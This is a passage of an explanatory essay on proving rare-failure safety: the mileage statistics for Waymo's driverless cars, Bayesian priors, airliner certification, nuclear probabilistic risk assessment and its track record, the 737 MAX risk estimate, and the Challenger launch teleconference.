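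*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance if no one died during the test. One death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million.

Other questions take much longer to answer. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars really were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a test would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing it. The same 100 cars would take about 500 years to drive that far.

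In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls calculations of this kind "just silly" because they assume such a small fleet. By Jones's figures, 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is correct, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads is closer to a product launch than to a test. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, there would be an average of three deaths in 275 million miles of driving.

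Delaying the release of driverless cars could also do harm. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that releasing the cars early would help them improve faster and save more lives overall, but warns that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry.

### When old miles stop counting

The 275 million figure depends on four assumptions that are all doubtful for driverless cars: the cars and their use stay the same, the test miles resemble future miles, the outcome of one mile does not affect another, and somebody notices every failure.

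A software update changes the car, so each release needs its own safety test. Waymo's driverless taxis drive over 4 million miles a week. Human drivers on comparable streets have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a new release would need about 14 million miles without one to show that it was no worse, which would take the fleet less than four weeks. Showing the same for deaths would take 275 million miles, or almost 16 months, and a company that updates its software more often than that would never complete the test for any one release.

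Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would reduce statistical power, and it notes that researchers on other car safety technology often pool data too. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but it can hide a temporary rise in crashes. If a faulty update made serious-injury crashes ten times as frequent for four weeks, we would expect about two in that period. Waymo's overall reduction in such crashes would fall only from 95 to about 92 per cent.

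Driving conditions differ from city to city. Waymo reports that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on comparable roads in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. None of Waymo's current cities gets appreciable snow, so even a perfect record there would be little evidence of how safely its cars would drive in winter in a city like Minneapolis.

A thousand trips through the same junction are weaker evidence of safety than a thousand trips through different ones. If the software misjudges flooded roads, many cars may fail on the same wet afternoon. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the statistics to tests that may depend on one another, and assumes that driving software will contain faults because it relies on imperfect machine learning.

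Unreported crashes are a smaller problem for driverless cars than for the human drivers they are compared with. Operators must report even minor contact that causes damage, whereas the federal road safety agency estimates that police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes involving human drivers.

Strigini, to whom Jones was replying, agrees that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong, but defends the calculation as a check on optimism, because a safety claim that fails under the best possible conditions will also fail under realistic ones.

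### What driverless cars have shown since

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, nearly always with a trained operator at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million for December 2025, so Waymo drove more than a third of the 271.3 million in the following six months.

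The table compares Waymo's crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows were calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
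| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | −82% |

Chance cannot explain these differences. Even for serious injuries, where Waymo has only three crashes, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 8.8, less than a sixth of the human figure. The largest gain is at junctions, where Waymo has 15 injury crashes between vehicles against a human figure of 404. The gain is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169. For head-on crashes that set off an airbag, the difference between 9 and 13 is not statistically significant.

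A more serious doubt is whether the human benchmark is fair. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and for injury crashes that people do not report, but cannot adjust it for the time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that partly addresses the last problem. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

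The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, made a separate comparison in July 2026. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The reduction varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives figures of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco, while the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.

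Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The institute's crash rate for Waymo is about twice Waymo's rate of injury crashes, so it probably includes more minor collisions, and a car could be much better at avoiding injuries than at avoiding minor damage. Still, the difference between 35 and 90 per cent is a good reason to check what a percentage measures before repeating it.

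*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars. This method doesn't need mileage data, but it cannot show how often the cars crash. If driverless cars are especially good at junctions, junction crashes should make up a smaller share of their total. The results cover every company that files federal crash reports and are in the same direction as Waymo's.

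Waymo's page also lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, but the cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, too few to prove much. Average human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and about 15 per cent of the time they would have none.

The fatality rate remains unsettled for the same reason. At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would include about three deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles for a significant result and does not report fatal crashes separately. It counts three crashes with a serious injury or worse, so at most three could have been fatal. If there were no deaths, the fleet would be just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold, but even one death would leave it far from it. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's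 comparisons cover only surface streets. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

The answer may not take centuries, however. Suppose Waymo's cars reduce deaths by 80 per cent from the national rate. There is then about an 87 per cent chance that they will have two deaths or fewer in their first 578 million miles, which would be enough to show a lower rate than human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would reach that distance around the end of 2027. Kalra and Paddock's longest estimates depended on a small fleet and a small improvement. Their main claim was that developers could not prove the cars' safety by test-driving them before release. Waymo's record does not contradict this, because most of the miles came after the cars had entered public service.

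Waymo uses a safety case, not the crash record, to decide whether a new release is ready. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

The calculations so far have used only a car's mileage. Engineers also have evidence from design reviews, simulations and experience with earlier models, which they can include by using Bayesian statistics. They start with a probability distribution for the failure rate, called the prior, and revise it as test results arrive.

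With a prior that represents complete ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini find that a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has this chance of surviving another *t* hours:

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

For a system that has run 1,000 hours without failure, the formula gives a 91 per cent chance of surviving the next 100 hours, an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and only a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving the next million. To give the system even odds of surviving a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, an assessor must essentially have believed in those odds before the test began.

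Most engineers can't justify a complete prior, but they may be able to defend a partial statement, such as "I am 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Countless prior distributions fit that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) apply this method to driverless cars.

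Let *h* be the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose that, before any driving, engineers have confidence *θ* that their car's rate is no more than a tenth of *h*. The most pessimistic prior places all of *θ* at exactly *h*/10. It places the remaining 1 − *θ* just above *h*, where the car fails the standard so narrowly that driving is least likely to expose it. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as people is

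*θ*e^(−*nh*/10) ÷ [*θ*e^(−*nh*/10) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*nh*)]

Setting this to 95 per cent gives the distance the car must drive:

| Confidence before driving (*θ*) | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | 0 |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) correctly notes that strong prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible amount. But the last row shows the danger, because engineers who start at 95 per cent have already assumed what they need to prove. Past success with the same development method justifies less confidence than they might hope. If all *m* earlier products met the target, and we knew nothing else, the next one's expected chance of success would be (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2). It takes 18 successes in a row to reach 95 per cent, and few software companies have even one product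 with a demonstrated failure rate this low.

In practice, most of *θ* will come from judgement about qualitative evidence. Writing it down as a number lets a sceptic see how much of the final confidence came from the driving record and how much from the engineers' judgement, which the final 95 per cent alone doesn't show.

More recent work tries to accumulate this evidence safely. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company releases cars in stages and uses each stage's safe operation to support a cautious prediction for the next. Other methods carry evidence over from one software version to the next, assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption needs its own evidence, since an update can also make a car worse.

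### Why airliners are reliable anyway

Airliners seem to contradict much of this. They are extremely reliable, yet no test could have shown this before they flew. In *Rational Accidents* (2023), the sociologist John Downer accepts that the reliability is real, because thousands of aircraft have shown it over decades of service, but argues that tests and regulators' calculations do not explain it.

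Downer's explanation is that manufacturers change their designs slowly. A new airliner keeps most of the principles of its predecessors, which have flown for many millions of hours, and investigators study each crash so that the next design can avoid its causes. So engineers know a great deal about how the new aircraft will behave, but they learned it from the service and crashes of earlier aircraft.

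The history of software certification supports Downer's doubts about the formal process. The aviation software standard prescribed good practice and set no numerical limit, because its drafters concluded that they could not estimate the probability of remaining errors with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini describe this as demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

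Even long service doesn't confirm the one-in-a-billion figure for a particular system. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly roughly 100 million hours in 30 years. If the system never failed in that time, the record would only show that its failure rate is below about 3 per 100 million hours, an upper bound thirty times the limit. Downer's account gives a reason to trust the system but doesn't establish its failure rate.

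It is also hard to test, because pilot training, engines and air traffic control improved while designs stayed conservative. Small changes are not always safe. Littlewood and Strigini warn that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another, and that repairs to some large programs eventually become as likely to do harm as good. Boeing's 737 MAX was the latest version of an airliner from the 1960s, but a new automatic flight-control function contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

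Driverless taxis are accumulating experience quickly, as airliners did, but their software changes much faster than airframes do. Downer doubts that the builders of nuclear reactors can follow aviation's example, because they build few reactors of each design and so learn slowly from operating them. The nuclear industry has relied heavily on accident probabilities that engineers calculate from models.

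## How far can calculated accident probabilities be trusted?

Nuclear meltdowns are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability by counting them, so engineers calculate it using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). PRA derives the probability of an accident from a model of how component failures and other events combine. Other industries often call it quantitative risk assessment. Apostolakis (2003) writes in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* that analysts use it to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are.

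### From two pumps to a meltdown

An analyst starts with the outcome to avoid, such as damage to the reactor core, and lists the initiating events that could lead to it. For each one, the analyst draws an event tree, which branches at every safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree traces the failure of a safeguard back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. The analyst gives each item a probability based on past experience or, where there is none, expert judgement. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results for the paths that end in core damage to get the total probability. The analyst also ranks the paths, and independent experts should then review the work.

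Imagine a reactor whose normal cooling pumps stop once every ten years. Two backup pumps then start, and either can cool the core alone. If both fail, the crew can connect a fire engine, which works nine times out of ten. The fault tree for the backup pumps is very small:

- Backup cooling fails if both of these happen:
  - pump A fails (1 in 1,000 demands)
  - pump B fails (1 in 1,000 demands)

Multiplying the two gives 1 in a million, so the chance of core damage in a year is 1/10 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 100 million. The inputs are all everyday numbers, and the result is tiny only because the analyst multiplied them.

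Multiplying in this way is valid only if the pumps fail independently. They may have come from the same factory, and the same technician may have fitted the wrong bearings to both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail from one shared cause. If each pump fails with probability *q*, and a share *β* of those failures comes from a cause that disables both, the chance of losing both is

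*βq* + [(1 − *β*)*q*]²

With *q* at 1 in 1,000 and *β* at a tenth, this comes to 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the first answer, and separate failures of the two pumps account for less than 1 per cent of it. A third identical pump would hardly help if the shared cause disabled all three, although assuming independence would make the calculated probability of system failure a thousand times lower.

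A flood that disables the pumps might also block the road for the fire engine. The table shows how much the calculated accident probability depends on these links, even though each pump fails once in 1,000 demands in every case.

| Assumption | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 1 in 100 million years |
| A tenth of pump failures share a cause | 1 in 1 million years |
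| The shared cause also stops the fire engine | 1 in 100,000 years |

### Bad data, hidden links and missing accidents

Poor input data, like dependence, can make the calculation wrong. Showing that a pump fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, by the rule for clean records, or 250 years of monthly tests on one pump. Analysts therefore combine records from many plants, whose pumps and maintenance may differ. If the true rate at this plant is 1 in 300, the chance that both pumps fail independently is about eleven times the calculated value.

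An analyst may also leave out a whole type of accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, objected in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000) that such studies covered damage to the reactor core but ignored the used fuel stored in pools nearby. Better data on pumps would not correct this. Leaving out an accident can only make the calculated total too low, whereas errors in the data can push it either way. The Texas City explosion happened during a restart, but some assessments cover only normal running. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) lists ignoring start-up and maintenance as a flaw.

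A plant's forty-year life is too short to reveal the error in a one-in-a-million estimate, but we can check whether different analysts get the same answer. Rae and colleagues review exercises in which several teams assessed the same plant from the same source data. The teams' estimates of the chance that a gas release would kill civilians commonly differed by more than a factor of a thousand, and in some cases by a factor of a million. Part of the spread arose because the teams could choose their own methods, but estimates from real consultancies would vary for the same reason.

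An error of that size matters most when someone compares the total with a limit. Suppose the limit for a dangerous aircraft fault is 1 in a million flight hours and the estimate is 0.8 in a million. The aircraft passes, but if the true rate is more than 25 per cent higher than the estimate, it should have failed. Rae and colleagues conclude that PRA does not give accurate totals. They still think that PRA done well probably helps people design safer systems, though they found no controlled evidence that it does so better than cheaper methods.

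### The Reactor Safety Study

The first large PRA of nuclear power had a political purpose. The US Atomic Energy Commission began it in 1972 to advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* reported that sixty scientists worked on the study under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, and that it cost three million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over reactor regulation, published it in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, also known by its report number, WASH-1400.

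Apostolakis recalls that experts had thought severe core damage was extremely unlikely and would always be catastrophic. Rasmussen's team estimated that it would happen once every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). This was far more often than the experts had assumed, but the team found that the consequences would often be limited. The team also found that radioactive material could bypass the containment building by a route that traditional safety analysis had missed.

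In its press release, the NRC said more simply that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities, and that someone living near a plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident.

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, had misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In response, the NRC set up a review group in 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group reported in September 1978. The commission's reply, which its chairman Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress the following January, sets out the group's findings.

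Lewis's group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study greatly understated their uncertainty, partly because the data were inadequate and nobody could properly quantify common-cause failures. The group called the executive summary a poor description of the report, and Lewis told the commission that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe. But the group praised the study for making reactor safety analysis more rational, and judged that fault trees and event trees, with adequate data, were the best available tools for estimating accident probabilities.

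On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's figure for overall accident risk reliable. In the same statement, it supported wider use of PRA. Staff could use the study's estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

That was a reasonable compromise, because some errors cancel in a comparison. If pumps fail three times as often as the analyst thinks, they probably do so in both designs. Errors in estimating common-cause failures are an exception. Suppose one design has two identical pumps and the other has one electric and one steam-driven pump. With *β* at 10 per cent for the identical pair and 1 per cent for the mixed pair, the second design looks about nine times better. Almost all of that advantage comes from the two values of *β*, the inputs Lewis's group trusted least.

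### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of water to the steam generators. Three emergency pumps started correctly, but no water got through for eight minutes because valves on both supply lines were closed, probably since a test two days earlier. One mistake had disabled the emergency system despite its multiple pumps and supply lines.

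The stuck relief valve did more damage. It had opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit and then failed to close, so coolant leaked away. A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but operators thought it meant the valve was shut. They also mistook a high water level in one part of the circuit for a sign of too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactive material escaped.

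Rasmussen's team had drawn attention to the right kinds of danger, although it had not analysed this plant or predicted this sequence. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The study found that small leaks contributed more to the risk, and that human error and common-cause failures mattered a great deal. One of the best arguments for PRA is that the study was a good guide to where the trouble would come from, even though the regulator had just called its estimate of total risk unreliable.

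The accident is weaker evidence about the total itself. American power reactors had run for only about 400 reactor-years by then, so the chance that one would have suffered core damage was between 0.4 and 4 per cent by the study's range. That suggests the estimate was too low, but one accident can't establish by how much.

### What 21,000 reactor-years show

The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 21,000 reactor-years. At the rates in the 1975 study, we would expect between 0.2 and 2.1 cases of core damage over that time. The actual number depends on what we count:

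| Count | Number | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as single accidents | 3 | 1 in 7,000 reactor-years |
| Each damaged reactor at those sites | 5 | 1 in 4,200 reactor-years |
| Also partial melting in early and experimental power reactors | about 10 | 1 in 2,100 reactor-years |

Even the lowest count, three accidents, is hard to reconcile with the optimistic end of the study's range. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about 1 in 760. Three accidents would be unsurprising at 1 in 10,000. If we treat the accidents as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 2,400 reactor-years.

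The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 did not fail independently, because the same tsunami flooded the emergency generators that should have powered their cooling. It is sensible to count the meltdowns as one accident when estimating how often such disasters happen, but better to count them as three when estimating how many reactors will be lost. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) that treats each reactor separately can miss this difference.

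Downer and Ramana (2020) say in *Empires built on sand* that catastrophic reactor accidents have been, on any reasonable count, orders of magnitude more frequent than official assessments predicted. This is true of the lowest figures. Areva, a French manufacturer, told a British regulator that its EPR design would suffer core damage about once in 1.6 million reactor-years. Westinghouse's figure for another new design, the AP1000, is once in 2.4 million. At these rates, we would expect about 0.01 accidents in 21,000 reactor-years.

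But nearly all of those reactor-years come from older designs, to which the AP1000's figure doesn't apply. Chernobyl's design was very different from the American reactors that Rasmussen's team studied, and Fukushima was exposed to tsunamis because of its site. The observed rate, based on three accidents, is between 1.4 and 14 times the rate the 1975 study estimated, a much smaller gap than the comparison with new designs suggests. American reactors alone have had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, and the uncertainty around a single event is wide enough to include the study's whole range.

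A defender of nuclear power could plausibly add that the old rate overstates today's risk because operators have learned from each accident. The recent record is too short to show whether the risk has fallen. No power reactor has melted down since 2011, but that period covers fewer than 7,000 reactor-years, which is only enough to rule out average rates above about one meltdown per 2,200 reactor-years.

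Experience can't confirm the AP1000's core-damage figure either, because that would take about 7 million reactor-years without a meltdown, or almost 18,000 years with 400 reactors running.

### What lies under "one in 2.4 million"

Nobody can test the figure, so confidence in it has to come from confidence in the model. Downer and Ramana argue that this confidence can't be high enough, because a reactor is complicated, engineers must infer its failure rate from how they think it works, and at such low probabilities even a small mistake in their understanding matters.

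They also say it would be almost nonsensical for an expert to be 99.9999999 per cent certain that a reactor won't fail but only 80 per cent certain that this number is correct. The statement does make sense, but the second number makes the first nearly irrelevant. Suppose experts are 80 per cent sure of the AP1000 calculation and think that, if it is wrong, the true rate is 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. Their overall estimate should be

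0.8 × 1/2,400,000 + 0.2 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/49,000

If the experts are 99 per cent sure, the answer is still only about 1 in 700,000. Further safeguards would reduce the first term of the sum, but the second would fall only if the experts also had better reasons to trust the model.

The approval of the AP1000 reactor provides two examples of such doubts. In an emergency, water from a tank on the roof runs down the outside of the steel vessel around the reactor, and air flowing through openings in the surrounding concrete building carries the heat away. The system needs no external power for up to 72 hours, which addresses the failure at Fukushima, but it depends on the building staying up.

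John Ma, a structural engineer at the NRC, doubted that Westinghouse had shown this. About 60 per cent of the building's wall is made of a type of prefabricated section that failed a standard test of how far it could bend without breaking. Westinghouse could not carry out another test in its facilities, so it used computer models based on data from similar structures. The NRC replied that the failed test was unsuitable for a new kind of structure and that the models used cautious values. Ma objected that nobody could know which values were cautious without the understanding of the structure that the missing test was meant to provide.

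Arnold Gundersen, a former nuclear industry executive, raised a different problem. The openings let in moisture that could corrode the steel vessel, and they would let radioactive material out if the vessel leaked. Westinghouse answered that regular inspections would find any corrosion in time. Gundersen pointed to plants where they hadn't, including Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, where corrosion had gone through the metal lining before anyone found it in 2009.

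The NRC may have been right about both objections, but a reader who sees only "one in 2.4 million" does not know that people disagree about the strength of a wall and the diligence of inspectors.

Downer and Ramana go further, but less convincingly, when they argue that the gaps in engineers' knowledge make reactors themselves unreliable, since the same knowledge goes into the design. A reactor can be safer than calculated, because engineers often respond to ignorance by making a wall thicker than their calculations require, and a crew may rescue a plant in a way that no analyst thought of. Downer and Ramana also cite the Lewis review to support their case without mentioning that it praised the method.

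### The 737 MAX

People made the same bad assumption about pilots twice with Boeing's 737 MAX, first when designing the aircraft and again when deciding whether it should keep flying. MCAS, the flight-control function behind the two crashes, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing up too steeply. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it.

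*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains why MCAS relied on a single sensor. Boeing's hazard assessment did not rate an unwanted activation of MCAS as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would treat it like a familiar fault in the motor that adjusts the tail, and respond within four seconds. The four-second figure came from Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, and an international panel of regulators later found no studies to support it.

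Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In simulator tests in 2012, one of its pilots responded in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of having shown them to the FAA. The simulator tests also left out some of the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

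After the first 737 MAX crash, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots what to do. In an analysis dated 3 December, it estimated that without a change to MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its life, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, which it expected by July 2019. A second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019.

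The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes was for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. The committee describes this as one crash every two years, but that is an average for the full fleet, and fewer than 400 aircraft were flying at the time. If each of the 4,800 flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, some 350 aircraft flying for seven months would have about a 2 per cent chance of a crash before the software was ready. Whether that risk was acceptable is debatable, but an official might understandably have thought that the fix could wait.

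The figure depended on the FAA's assumption that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the other 99 were supposed to react within ten seconds, amid what the committee's chairman called a "cacophony" of alarms. If half of pilots failed, the same calculation would give about one expected crash before July, and a 65 per cent chance of at least one.

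A faulty sensor had already triggered MCAS on two flights of the same Lion Air aircraft, one of which ended in a crash. Two flights are very little evidence, and those pilots had not received the directive, but the flights did not support a pilot failure rate of 1 in 100. If the FAA had shown the result for a range of pilot failure rates, its officials would have seen that the decision depended almost entirely on this rate, which nobody had measured.

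Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, defended the decision. According to Aerospace America, the agency had believed its emergency directive was sufficient. The House committee could not establish which senior officials had seen the estimate. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes a later review by the National Academies of Sciences, which made 13 recommendations to improve the method. The FAA declined to discuss the 2018 analysis with the reviewers.

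### Risk-informed and risk-based decisions

Human behaviour and software, which caused the trouble, were already known weaknesses of PRA. In his defence of the method, Apostolakis, an MIT professor who later served as an NRC commissioner, listed what it handled badly or not at all in 2003: human errors during an accident, software failures, safety culture, and mistakes in design and manufacturing. By the committee's account, the 737 MAX involved most of these.

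He argues that analysts use PRA to find out how a system can fail and which failures matter most, and he does not defend it as a way to get an accurate total. He adds that experienced analysts become more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower. The uncertainties would exist whether or not anyone calculated them.

Two examples make a persuasive case for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A traditional review of the space shuttle's auxiliary power units identified 313 ways in which they could fail and put 106 on a critical list. A PRA found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99 per cent of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of those 20 were missing from the list. At an incinerator for chemical weapons in Tooele, Utah, a PRA found that vapour could build up and ignite in an airlock. The builders added a vent, and the operators limited how long anything could stay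 inside. These changes were worth making even if the calculated probability of ignition was wrong by a factor of ten.

Apostolakis's main reply to critics is that decisions should be risk-informed rather than risk-based. In a risk-based decision, the regulator relies on the calculated risk alone. If a plant wants to remove a backup pump and the calculated risk stays below the limit, the regulator agrees. In a risk-informed decision, the regulator also considers evidence and principles outside the calculation, such as safety margins and defence in depth (several layers of protection in case one fails). The NRC adopted this approach in a 1995 policy statement, where it said that PRA should complement its traditional methods. In 1998 it issued guidance on using risk calculations to change the requirements for individual plants.

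The distinction is good, but it depends on how people behave. Apostolakis acknowledges that there was no formal method for combining the two kinds of evidence, so decision-makers had to rely on their own judgement. An official who gives the number nearly all the weight can still call the decision risk-informed. Downer and Ramana argue that regulators do this with the worst accidents, using their very low probabilities to justify leaving them out of emergency plans and decisions about where to build.

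A wrong calculation can do more harm when it is used to remove a safeguard than when it is used to add one. Apostolakis describes industries as first using PRA to find dangers they had missed and later, as their confidence grows, to relax requirements that seem to add little safety. If the Tooele calculation had been wrong, the plant would have had an unnecessary vent. If a regulator removes a safeguard because of a wrong calculation, the plant may run for decades before anyone finds out that the safeguard was needed. It is therefore reasonable to demand much better evidence for removing a safeguard than for adding one.

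## What happened when the Challenger engineers were asked for numbers?

Before each space shuttle flight, NASA expected its contractors to show that their parts of the vehicle were ready. On the evening of 27 January 1986, the engineers responsible for Challenger's booster rockets were instead trying to show that theirs were not. NASA managers asked them to quantify their concern, and they couldn't. The shuttle took off the next morning and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing its crew of seven. The episode is the closest thing to a test of the critics' third claim, that a demand for numbers excludes other evidence.

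### Cold rubber

Morton Thiokol, the contractor, built each booster from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with the secondary ring as a backup to the primary. When the booster ignited, the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the rings had to fill the gap within a fraction of a second. If the primary ring was slow, hot gas could get past it, which engineers called blow-by. Gas could also burn away part of a ring, which they called erosion. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, both organisations increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

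Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had inspected the boosters from a January 1985 flight that followed a severe cold spell. Thiokol calculated that the flight's O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) at launch. On two joints, Boisjoly found that the grease between the rings had turned black as coal, over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. After a flight that October with the rings at 75°F, the discolored grease was light grey and covered arcs of only 30 to 40 degrees. Boisjoly later wrote in *Telecon Meeting* that his memory of the January inspection drove him to oppose launching Challenger.

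The engineers also had measurements. Boisjoly's colleague Arnold Thompson had squeezed a ring between two plates, then moved the plates apart, roughly as a joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. Pressure in a booster builds in about 0.6 seconds, so even the 75°F result was alarming. But most flights at about that temperature had no blow-by, and rings at 47 to 50°F had held when Thiokol fired four full-size motors on the ground. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), who describe these tests, suggest that gas pressure may have helped push the rings into place.

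In September 1985, Boisjoly listed information that might help find the cause of the damage, including the temperatures at earlier launches. According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers received none of it.

### The teleconference

The forecast for the planned launch time was 26°F (−3°C). The first request for numbers came from within Thiokol. Allan McDonald, who directed the company's booster motor project and was in Florida for the launch, told the Presidential Commission that he had asked the engineers in Utah for calculations and a recommended launch temperature, with their reasons for it.

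The main discussion began at about 8.45 that evening among Thiokol's engineers in Utah, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, and a group at the launch site. Boisjoly explained that cold made the rings harder and slower to seal, and later compared the difference to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. Someone asked him to quantify his concerns. According to his testimony to the Presidential Commission, he replied that he had no data to do so, but knew the launch would be "away from goodness in the current data base". When someone else pointed out that blow-by had also occurred at 75°F, Boisjoly answered that it had been much worse on the cold flight. Someone again asked for data to support this, and he had nothing more to offer.

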